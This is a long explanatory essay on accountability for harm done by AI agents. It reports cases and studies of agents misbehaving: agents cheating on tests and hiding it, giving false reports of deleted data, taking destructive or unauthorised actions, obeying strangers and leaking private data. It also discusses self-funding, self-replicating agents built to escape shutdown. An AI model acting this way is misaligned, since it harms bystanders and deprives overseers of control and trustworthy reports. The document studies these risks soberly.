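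Nobody seems to have looked very hard for the operator. In his first post, Shambaugh called it impossible in practice to find the computer that such an agent runs on. A month later he told Weiss that one possible route was to subpoena GitHub for the account's email address, then subpoena the email company, and continue from there. But he also said he did not think the article was libellous, although his own posts had called it defamatory. It is hard to get a court to unmask anyone without a legal claim, so the operator may have stayed hidden mainly because the harm, while real, was not the kind that people sue over.

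*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that some combinations of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable however hard anyone tries, because nobody in them can answer questions and face consequences. The researchers drew up 20 diagnostic questions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. When they applied these to OpenClaw, with MJ Rathbun as the main incident, they found 17 of the 20 conditions the questions test for. They also describe the agent as having an identity that passed as human while its operator was out of sight, which left observers with nobody else to blame.

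The facts of the case don't support the stronger claims. MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an agent, which Shambaugh told Weiss was lucky for him. The agent had an operator, who could probably have been traced by subpoena and who shut it down. Nguyen and colleagues allow that accountability can become possible if the configuration changes, but almost any success could count as such a change, so it is hard to see what would prove them wrong. Their list works better as a description of how ordinary difficulties accumulate. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability, volunteers write many of its plug-ins, several companies supply the models, and the agent could publish faster than anyone was checking. Their analysis adds little evidence because it relies on three public sources, one of which is Shambaugh's own account.

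### Rules for contributors that are not people

matplotlib at least had a rule for this situation. Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, compared the AI policies of six open-source organisations and found that only two explicitly deal with agents that act without human approval. These are matplotlib and LLVM, a project that makes tools for building programming languages. The other four are SymPy (a Python library for algebra), OpenInfra, the Apache Software Foundation and the Linux Foundation. Their policies make "the contributor" responsible, without addressing what happens when no human contributor exists.

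The researchers scored each policy from 0 to 5 on six subjects: disclosure of AI use, responsibility, human oversight, licensing, enforcement and maintainers' workload. On responsibility, LLVM and matplotlib scored 4, OpenInfra 3 and the rest 2. Total scores ranged from 7 out of 30 for the Linux Foundation to 20 for LLVM. Apache and the Linux Foundation wrote their policies mainly to deal with copyright, and both scored 4 on licensing, so a low total doesn't necessarily indicate neglect. The scores are also judgements, and Manita had proposed a change to SymPy's policy, so he was not a neutral observer of that project.

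That change came out of the same episode. MJ Rathbun sent SymPy a pull request on 11 February, and contributors recognised the account the next day. One pointed out on the project's mailing list that SymPy's AI policy assumed a human operator, whereas with an agent "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". Manita proposed an amendment on 13 February. SymPy closed the proposal without adopting it, but the issue was still open on 7 May.

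Even the two stricter policies mostly protect the code. LLVM treats the human contributor as the author, fully accountable for the work and able to answer questions about it. matplotlib can ban an account that breaks its rule and report the account to GitHub. But a banned operator can open another account, and neither policy gives maintainers a way to reach an operator who ignores the policy. Shambaugh set off the attack by enforcing matplotlib's rule.

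The burden on volunteers is also growing. Manita and Amari cite a count by the company SecurityScorecard of more than 41,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet. They also report that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, ended their bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws, because they received so many poor AI-generated reports. With AI, producing a contribution takes much less effort than checking one. Shambaugh wants platforms to require identification that ties each agent to its operator, which would take some of this work away from maintainers.

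### Agents that pay their own bills

The mission in MJ Rathbun's profile was to "bootstrap my existence by creating value through code", but the agent depended on its operator and stopped when that person deleted its server. A self-sovereign agent would not depend on an operator in this way. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels between an ordinary agent and one that needs no human sponsor.

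| Level | What the agent can do | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks using a sponsor's money and accounts | The sponsor, by ending the program or withdrawing its access |
| 2. Self-funding | Controls its own money and takes in enough to cover its costs | The host it runs on, however much money it has |
| 3. Replicating | Also starts new copies of itself faster than others remove them | Probably no single host |
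| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also changes its own methods when platforms or markets change | No single party, though services could refuse to deal with it |

The step to level 2 depends on the first of two conditions. Over some period, such as a week, the agent's expected revenue must be at least equal to its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(hosting) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue. The costs are for running the language model, using outside tools, renting a server, paying transaction fees, and redoing failed work.

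According to the paper, one developer reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, roughly ten cents a post. The paper also cites a report by MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, that one of its models can run for about a dollar an hour. An agent running on such a model all week would spend $168 on it. If it also spent $10 on hosting, $8 on tools, $2 on transaction fees and $20 on failed attempts, its costs would total $208. With an income of $200, it would lose $8 a week, and $80 of savings would last ten weeks. If the price of the model halved and nothing else changed, including the agent's skill, its costs would fall to $124 and it would make $76 a week.

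An agent that meets the condition exactly would not last long, because E[R] is an average. With limited savings and nobody to lend it money, it will eventually have a run of bad weeks long enough to bankrupt it, so it needs a surplus or a backer. The condition also counts revenue from any source, including gifts, speculation and fraud, and Qu and colleagues worry that an agent rewarded for staying solvent could drift into spam or scams because they pay better.

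Qu and colleagues' evidence on whether agents can support themselves through honest work is already old. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test on real freelance projects such as architectural design and 3D modelling, in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. The models of late 2026 are far more capable and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so 2.5% is no longer a reasonable guide to what an agent could earn, at least in programming. To make a profit, though, an agent must also find a customer, satisfy them and get paid, and the strongest models tend to cost much more than a dollar an hour. Qu and colleagues point out that the field lacks good tests that measure revenue and cost together, and this gap matters more now that ability is less of an obstacle.

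The second condition, which separates level 3 from level 2, is that new copies start faster than hosts and others remove old ones. When an agent starts three copies a day, the population grows if hosts remove two and shrinks if they remove four. This comparison assumes steady rates, which probably overstates the agent's chance of persisting. Copies of one agent are likely to share a model supplier, a payment service or a flaw, so one company's decision could stop many of them at once. They would also compete with one another for the same work, making the first condition harder to meet as their numbers grow.

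Qu and colleagues argue that some people will build agents they can't control because an agent that no single platform can suspend may earn more reliably, and that others will release one as an experiment or out of ideology. They expect early versions to share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer part of their earnings, because that is how developers would profit. These payments would leave a trail for investigators, so the hardest developers to trace would be those who take no money from their agents.

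### Truth Terminal, Spore.fun and Automaton

Agents that look independent often have an owner. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in early 2026, seemed to have about 1.5 million members. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind them, an average of 88 agents per person. One researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts.

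**Truth Terminal** is a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. It became famous in 2024, when the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin and traders bid up a joke cryptocurrency it had been promoting. With that money, the chatbot could probably meet the first condition many times over. But the money came from human gifts and speculation, and the chatbot has a well-known human creator, Andy Ayrey, who has overseen its posts. Ayrey could stop it, the social network could close its account, and the company supplying its model could cut it off. Qu and colleagues call it a partial form of a self-sovereign agent, but for accountability it is closer to a system with a known operator.

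**Spore.fun** is a project, begun in 2024, whose agents have their own wallets, issue digital tokens to raise money, and produce successor agents. They run inside secure hardware that prevents even the person who launched an agent from reading or copying its keys. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) cites an observational study in which some of the agents survived and others died out under market pressure, while their descendants came to behave differently from one another. The study observed real systems, but Hu also worked on it. Qu and colleagues are more skeptical, noting that most projects of this kind depend on a single source of income, usually joke currencies, so a change in one platform's rules could ruin them.

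Hu and Fangting argue that responsibility for an agent whose operator is hidden or absent is spread across model providers, hardware makers, computing networks and token holders. They overstate the case when they say none of these parties can stop the agent, because the owner of secure hardware can turn the machine off even without being able to see inside the program. Their paper also lists other ways to cut off an agent's resources, such as having the issuers of digital currencies freeze its funds. Any of these would require several companies to act together, and they would first have to know which agent to act against.

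**Automaton**, an open-source agent released in February 2026 by Sigil Wen's Conway Research, has the boldest publicity. Conway Research's *Automaton* promises a self-improving, self-replicating agent with "No human operator required" and warns, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, explains that the agent regularly checks its balance, cuts its spending when money is short, and stops at zero. It buys computing from a service called Conway Cloud, which accepts digital currency and requires no account or proof of identity.

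TBPN Digest's interview summary *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reports that thousands of these agents are already running and that some use up $1,000 of server credit within minutes. This is the founder's claim about his own product, and using up credit quickly is not evidence that an agent can earn it. Christopher, who would like to see more experiments of this kind, wrote at the time that the service had not yet shown it could deliver at meaningful scale. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* calls the project's main claim provocative and connects it with a gradual loss of human influence.

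Wen announced in a project update that he had bought more servers for Conway Cloud because it was expanding. Agents on those servers therefore have an identifiable host, who can turn the machines off however much money the agents have. But Automaton's code is public, so other people can run it on machines that Wen doesn't control. A host that doesn't ask for identification may be able to stop an agent but unable to tell a victim who launched it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to the project more broadly, arguing that agents like this lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI, when the technology should be providing guardrails.

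### Agents that outlive their owners

Neither the publicity for these projects nor the research on them documents harm by a fully ownerless agent. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues acknowledged the "current absence" of fully self-sovereign agents, although they expect them in the near term. The agent MJ Rathbun caused harm, but it had an operator all along.

A person harmed by an ownerless agent might not be able to tell that it had no owner. For six days, MJ Rathbun looked to Shambaugh much like an ownerless agent. It had a working account and a blog, and nobody answered his requests for its operator to come forward. He learned that it had an operator only because the operator chose to tell him.

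For now, anyone studying ownerless agents has to imagine them. Hu and Fangting use speculative design, which explores a possible future through made-up objects. Their object is a technical standard for Ethereum, dated 20 February 2035, that requires every AI agent on the network to have a human owner and a named heir. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers maintain together, so no one company can shut it down. Hu and Fangting call an agent that has lost its owner "feralized", by analogy with domestic animals that have gone wild.

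The comparison with feral animals includes an argument about how harm might arise. An owner who watches an agent can notice when its behaviour changes and correct it. If the owner dies or loses the keys, the agent's wallet still works and the agent keeps running unchecked. Behaviour that brings in money then tends to persist, whether or not the owner would have approved of it. Similarly, outdoor cats, both feral and owned, kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States because healthy cats are good at hunting. The law generally holds owners responsible for the animals they keep, while the public bears the harm done by feral ones.

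Hu and Fangting test their imaginary standard in a six-move game that they played with the help of language models. One side designs rules and the other looks for ways around them.

1. A person launches an agent, which pays its own costs and sends its owner the profit.
2. The owner dies. The network has no way of knowing this, so the agent keeps trading.
3. The new standard sets up a registry of deaths. When an owner dies, the heir can claim the agent. If no heir comes forward, a community vote chooses a steward, and if the vote fails, the agent passes into common ownership.
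4. Thieves register a living owner as dead and take the agents. Others hide a real death so that they can keep collecting the profits. Worst of all, the standard gives heirs a reason to kill.
5. The designers add more witnesses, a waiting period and a chance for the supposedly dead person to object. Each repair brings back an institution, such as a notary or a court, that the network's founders had wanted to do without.
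6. An agent invents a human owner on paper, names an heir it controls, and inherits itself. The registry shows that everything is in order.

Designers can always add a stricter identity check, and an agent might always get past it. A registry can list an owner for every agent even when some of those owners do not exist. Human fraudsters already do this kind of thing with shell companies and borrowed identities, so an agent would not need to be very clever to do it.

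The story is much weaker as a forecast, because its authors chose the moves and no real agent has made the last one. The second move is the most plausible, because people die and lose passwords all the time, but it leaves out how much upkeep software needs. Companies retire old models, websites change, and Qu and colleagues report that agents which modify themselves can get worse at tasks they used to manage. Most abandoned agents would probably break down or run out of money before they became dangerous. The few that kept working would be the ones to worry about. Hu and Fangting also point out that if an agent on a blockchain runs out of money, anyone could start it up again by putting money into its wallet, even decades later.

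## Experiments on agents and on the people who delegate to them

Only MJ Rathbun's operator knows what they told the agent to do, but researchers who run their own agents can record every message and change one condition at a time. Other experiments study people, either by measuring how honestly they behave when a machine acts for them or by asking observers whom they blame when a machine causes harm.

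### Agents that took orders from strangers

For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, as MJ Rathbun did. Each could run commands on its own virtual machine and had an email account, stored files and access to the chat service Discord. Each agent's owner was the operator who had set it up and could change its permissions, and everyone else was a non-owner.

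The first case began with a harmless request to an agent called Ash.

1. A researcher who was not Ash's owner asked it to keep a secret, a made-up password. Ash agreed, within limits.
2. Ash promised to reply only by email, but posted its reply on a public Discord channel, which revealed that there was a secret.
3. The researcher asked Ash to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails and suggested partial solutions, but the researcher kept pushing.
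4. Ash worked out that it could reset its whole email setup. It called this the "nuclear" option and asked the researcher to confirm, which the researcher did.
5. Ash ran the reset and lost access to its mail. It had not asked its owner.
6. Ash reported that the secret was gone. The owner checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there.

Ash wiped the email software on its own machine. The software had taken a long time to install, and the owner had to reinstall it by hand. The emails survived, so the damage was smaller than the paper suggests when it calls this the deletion of the owner's entire mail server.

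The paper names five candidates for blame without choosing between them. The researcher who made the request looks most at fault, because they approved a step that Ash had described as nuclear, and the system belonged to someone else. (The study had invited researchers to try such requests, so the blame is hypothetical.) The owner could have limited who could give Ash orders. OpenClaw's developers could have made such limits the default, instead of giving the agent free use of the command line. The model's developer could have trained it to check with the owner before doing anything irreversible. Blaming Ash, the fifth candidate, would achieve little, since it has no money and its account of what happened was wrong.

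As with PocketOS, any one of several precautions would probably have prevented the harm, so each party can point to what the others failed to do. That matters more if the person who made the request is an anonymous stranger, because the owner is then the easiest party to find, despite knowing nothing about the request. In this case the owner was also the victim, but in other cases agents exposed outsiders' information. When a non-owner claimed to be in a hurry, Ash gave him a list of 124 emails with the senders' addresses, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email, which contained the number along with bank and medical details.

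One reason for these failures is that OpenClaw identifies the owner to the model in plain text. Messages from strangers also reach the model as text, and it has no reliable way to verify who sent them. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was most insistent or had spoken most recently. This also complicates investigations, because an instruction in an agent's log doesn't prove that the operator gave it.

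The agents resisted some attempts. One refused to forge the sender's address on an email, and an agent called Jarvis refused to alter stored messages. Another agent, Doug, warned an agent called Mira that the same researcher was making suspicious requests to both of them, and they agreed to be more cautious.

The study's participants were experts looking for weaknesses. People also started most of the agents' actions, because the agents rarely acted on their own initiative even when told to. The cases are therefore better evidence about agents obeying the wrong person than about agents running for months with nobody in charge.

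### Cheating that spreads between agents

In one of the later cases, a non-owner planted rules in an agent's memory, and the agent shared a link to them with another agent without being asked. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this kind of spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

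Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed. Agents had instructions not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected wrong answer.

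Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model called gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of one another's submissions, 94% of those that saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still did so when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats went on to cheat. Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. But a rejected cheat still shows an agent how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass, so part of the effect may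 come from agents learning a method.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In one experiment without a planted cheat, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was any cheating to copy. The cause was a sentence telling team members that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents working alone who read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams who did not read it.

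This result complicates the idea of harm with no author. No single agent was responsible for the cheating, but one person, an easily identified operator, had written the instructions, used the faulty test and set up the shared record. Responsibility would be spread among people only if the agents belonged to different operators, as they might on an open-source project that anyone can contribute to. Vaid's experiments did not test that case.

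Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had been accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

If those agents had belonged to 256 different people, the cheating would have been hard to trace to its source. In the experiment where Vaid checked for copying, every agent that cheated had written its own code. An investigator therefore could not have found out who learned from whom by comparing the programs, and would have needed a log of what each agent had read.

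Warnings were much more effective before the system had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat about a cheat that had no label, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat. Seeing an accepted cheat also had less effect after a fresh start. Within one conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated.

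These experiments may help explain how OpenAI's agents came to cheat together before the Hugging Face attack, although those agents were doing different work and nobody had planted a cheat. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and the cheating harmed nobody. The counts also depend partly on language models, which read the suspicious submissions and decided whether they were cheats. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at identifying cheats, and proposes building known loopholes into tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

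### How much the choice of model matters

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently from the OpenAI models in Vaid's experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to compare how often 20 models cheat at ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

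*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. At a real company, the other team would have been harmed by an agent it had never dealt with.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. Small differences mean little, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Large differences are hard to attribute to chance, and they occur even between models from the same company, as Google's results show.

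A developer whose model cheats in half of its runs can hardly argue that cheating is unavoidable when a competitor's model cheats in fewer than one run in a hundred. An operator who chooses the model that cheats more often after the figures are public also has less of an excuse. But the rate doesn't measure how serious the cheating was. A run in which the model deletes another team's file counts the same as one in which it fools a scorer. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes it difficult for a business to judge how closely the tests resemble its own work. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

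A model's rate can also change a lot with its surroundings. In Vaid's experiments, the same OpenAI model's rate went from 7% to 94% without retraining. Vaid also cites a 2026 experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, which roughly reverses Vaid's own ranking of the two companies.

Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated may not help. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and that all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. Ash's false report about the deleted email could have been an honest error, if the agent had misjudged what the reset did. Whether a false report is deliberate or mistaken, an investigator needs records that do not come from the agent.

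### Whether delegating makes people less honest

The operators in these experiments wanted honest work. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) instead studied people who could profit if a machine cheated for them, in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

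The main task was to roll a die ten times and report the results. Participants earned one cent for each point they reported, so an honest person would make 35 cents on average, while someone who always claimed a six would make 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine report for them. The researchers varied how participants instructed the machine.

| How the rolls were reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
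|---|---|---|
| In person | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| By a machine following rules | Specified what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By a machine learning from examples | Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest training data | About 50% |
| By a machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The figures come from an experiment with 597 people who had no choice about delegating, and a second with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate. The results were almost the same in both. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and that a vague instruction lets them profit without explicitly asking for anything dishonest. They had also expected the vaguer methods to lead more people to delegate, but about half of the participants did so under each method. So although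 people took advantage of vague instructions when they were available, they do not seem to have delegated for that reason.

MJ Rathbun's operator gave instructions that were more like the dial than the rules. The experiments make it more plausible that someone who would never write an article like the one attacking Shambaugh could set up an agent in a way that made one more likely. They do not show that this operator wanted the attack.

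Distance from the act seems to matter more than whether the helper is a machine. In a further experiment, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human assistant and an AI model, and found no clear evidence that people asked the AI to cheat more. The researchers repeated the comparison with a task in which people reported income and paid a 35% tax on it, which went to the Red Cross. People intended a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%, a small difference.

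Human and AI assistants differed far more in how they responded than in the instructions they received. When someone asked for full cheating in the die task, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and human assistants 42%, although the humans would have earned a bonus for complying. In the tax task the figures were 61% and 26%. A human assistant can stop the harm by refusing, and a court can question one who complies as a witness. When an AI model complies, a court has only the model's records, if somebody kept them.

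The researchers also tested warnings. A general reminder about fairness was less effective than a sentence at the end of the user's instructions forbidding the model to misreport die rolls "under any circumstances". GPT-4 and the other models in the study are several generations old, but newer models show a similar pattern when they cheat for their own score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and a prohibition increased cheating in four models. An explicit ban is a simple precaution that a careful operator should take, but it cannot replace checking the agent's work.

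The experiments on people have limits too. The stakes were a few cents, nobody punished the cheats, and the die task had no victim apart from the researchers who paid for it. The experiments also measured dishonesty, not carelessness. Participants who set the dial to maximum profit had a good idea of what would happen, whereas many operators in real incidents failed to check.

### Whom observers blame

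Research on blame began with machines that share control with a person. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could take over, and each could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

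Awad and colleagues worried that juries would underreact to faults in automated cars, and suggested that national rules might regulate the cars' safety better than lawsuits would. Their result fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone and the aftermath of the Uber crash, when only the safety driver faced charges.

People seem to receive less blame and punishment when they are further from the harmful act. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers escaped punishment more easily when they delegated to a machine rather than to another person. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies of hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a human did, and less willing to hold the company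 responsible or find it legally liable. The main reason was that people do not think of an algorithm as prejudiced.

People sometimes blame machines more than humans. In 13 studies reported in *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge a human or a robot that had to decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several others. Participants blamed the robot more than the human for refusing to act, possibly because they sympathised with a human who faced an impossible choice. Blame did not differ consistently when the human or robot did act.

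People may also want to punish a machine without believing that it would do any good. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies with 3,559 participants, which found support for punishing automated systems even though participants did not think the systems had mental states. Participants doubted that the punishment would deter anyone or give wrongdoers what they deserved. They were also unwilling to let the systems own assets, so the systems would have nothing to pay victims with. Some philosophers argue that such blame has no fitting target, but many of these participants seem to have felt the urge to blame anyway.

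### Whether distance weakens both care and blame

Köbis and colleagues found that people who delegate and then stay uninvolved behave less honestly, and Feier and colleagues found that others punish them less. If both results hold for AI agents, an operator who gives vague orders has weaker scruples and less to fear from public opinion.

In the findings on shared control, by contrast, people who stay close to a machine can end up with more of the blame. Together, these results suggest that an operator who reviews an agent's work and misses an error might attract more blame than one who never looked, even though the first took more care. That would give operators a reason not to review. No experiment described here compared those two operators directly, so this is a guess based on studies of cars and laboratory games.

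How well the blame studies apply to agents is also uncertain. Most of the studies involve two or three parties, and participants know about all of them. Harm from an AI agent can also involve a host, a separate software developer and a stranger who sent the agent instructions, as in Ash's case. Observers may blame whoever is visible when the operator is hidden, but none of these studies tested that.

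In the die task run by Köbis and colleagues, people who had written instructions in ordinary language classed 25% of them as requests for dishonesty, while independent readers classed 40% that way, mostly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. The readers could judge the instructions only because the researchers had kept them. They may have been too suspicious, but vague wording seems to have reassured the writers more than the readers. Dong and Bocian (2024) found a related bias in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, where people held an AI responsible for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's.

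## Philosophical arguments about responsibility gaps

Experiments on whom people blame cannot establish whom they ought to blame. Some philosophers argue that nobody ought to be blamed for certain harms caused by learning machines, however good the records are. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave this situation its name.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts from how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies what a device will do, and an operator who knows this can control it. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias argues that learning machines disrupt this division of responsibility.

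1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control, meaning that they could freely choose between alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so its maker cannot predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
3. The operator can't either, because no manual fully describes the machine, and it may work too fast or have too much information for a person to supervise it.
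4. So some of the harm that it causes is the responsibility of neither the maker nor the operator.
5. Society will go on using such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work, so there will be more and more harm of this kind.

One of his examples is a robot dog that learns to save battery power by galloping and then runs into a child. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy.

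The knowledge requirement is too strict, because people are often responsible for harm they did not foresee but should have. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gives the example of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program overloaded thousands of computers on the internet in 1988. A bug made the program do far more damage than Morris intended, but few people excused him for that reason.

Matthias's point about prediction holds for particular events but much less for kinds of event. In another of his examples, an elevator that learns from the traffic in a building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have known who would be stranded, or when. But Matthias stresses that a machine learning by trial and error is bound to make errors, so the manufacturer could expect some long waits and add a rule that sends an elevator to anyone who has waited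 five minutes. He objects that statistical knowledge is no guarantee against a particular error, which is true, but people are ordinarily held responsible for risks they know only as statistics. A driver who speeds past a school is responsible for the danger even without knowing which child might step out. In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning.

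Today's AI agents only partly fit Matthias's description. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it is in use, so an agent changes mainly through its notes, its files and what it reads. OpenClaw agents can edit their own personality files, which comes close to a machine rewriting its rules. But anyone can read those files, whereas Matthias worried about knowledge stored in a neural network, which people can only test from outside. Such tests, like Gray Swan's measurements of cheating, also make some behaviour foreseeable.

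The argument still holds for a narrower class of harm, in which the maker tested the machine properly, the operator took sensible precautions, and the machine then did something of a kind that neither had reason to expect.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Eight years before Matthias, Nissenbaum had warned that computers were eroding accountability, but she gave a different reason. On her view, accountable people step forward to answer for harm they are to blame for. She feared that people in a computerised society would stop doing so, some because they could not tell who was to blame and others because they wanted to avoid blame. Her 1996 essay, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, describes four barriers to accountability. She and three colleagues later applied them to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022).

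The barrier Nissenbaum calls "many hands" arises because teams build software, often from parts that other teams wrote. The person whose action led directly to the harm is often not the one who made the bad decision. In the Therac-25 accidents, the technician was closest to the overdose, but other people had left out the interlocks and tested too little. Nissenbaum insists that someone is still to blame in such a case, even if it is hard to see who. She criticises Leveson and Turner, whose investigation she relies on, for not wanting to criticise anyone.

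Bugs are a barrier to accountability when people treat them as a natural hazard of programming. Nissenbaum compares two engineering disasters. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed although its designers had followed the best standards of their day, while NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* despite a known weakness in its seals. If people excuse every bug as they might excuse the bridge's collapse, nobody looks for the bugs that, like the shuttle disaster, could have been prevented. Cooper and colleagues add that machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because some error is unavoidable. The developers of a skin-cancer detector with a promised accuracy of 94% can attribute any wrong diagnosis to the expected 6% error rate. If its accuracy later drops well below 94%, they may call that a bug too, even when careless work caused it.

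People also blame the computer itself. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting death, since the bullet played a part but intended nothing. Medsker and Virmani's objection to calling systems autonomous is a recent version of this criticism.

Her last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim all the rights of an owner, but their licences disclaim responsibility for what the software does. A Doberman's owner has no such licence to disclaim responsibility if the dog escapes and bites someone.

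Nissenbaum argues that these barriers come from how companies produce software and how institutions use it, so people can lower them. She proposes a professional standard of care, which would help separate sloppy work from bad luck, and strict liability for the producers of some kinds of software. If Matthias is right, a standard of care cannot close the gap, because everyone in his cases met the standard. Nissenbaum would presume that someone is accountable until a careful investigation finds otherwise. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) goes further, arguing that the supposed AI gap is either the old problem of many hands or a case where a group is responsible.

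The best-documented incidents support Nissenbaum, because Uber, PocketOS and its suppliers, and OpenAI all made identifiable decisions that a more careful organisation would probably have made differently. This doesn't refute Matthias, since investigators may still find a case in which everyone was careful. But it suggests that people often claim there is a responsibility gap before they have investigated.

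### Why a gap might be worse than an accident

Even a real responsibility gap might not matter much. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle with a long radio delay and loses it down a hole in a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society covers the loss through taxes or insurance. People routinely accept blameless accidents, so it isn't obvious why one involving a learning machine should be more troubling.

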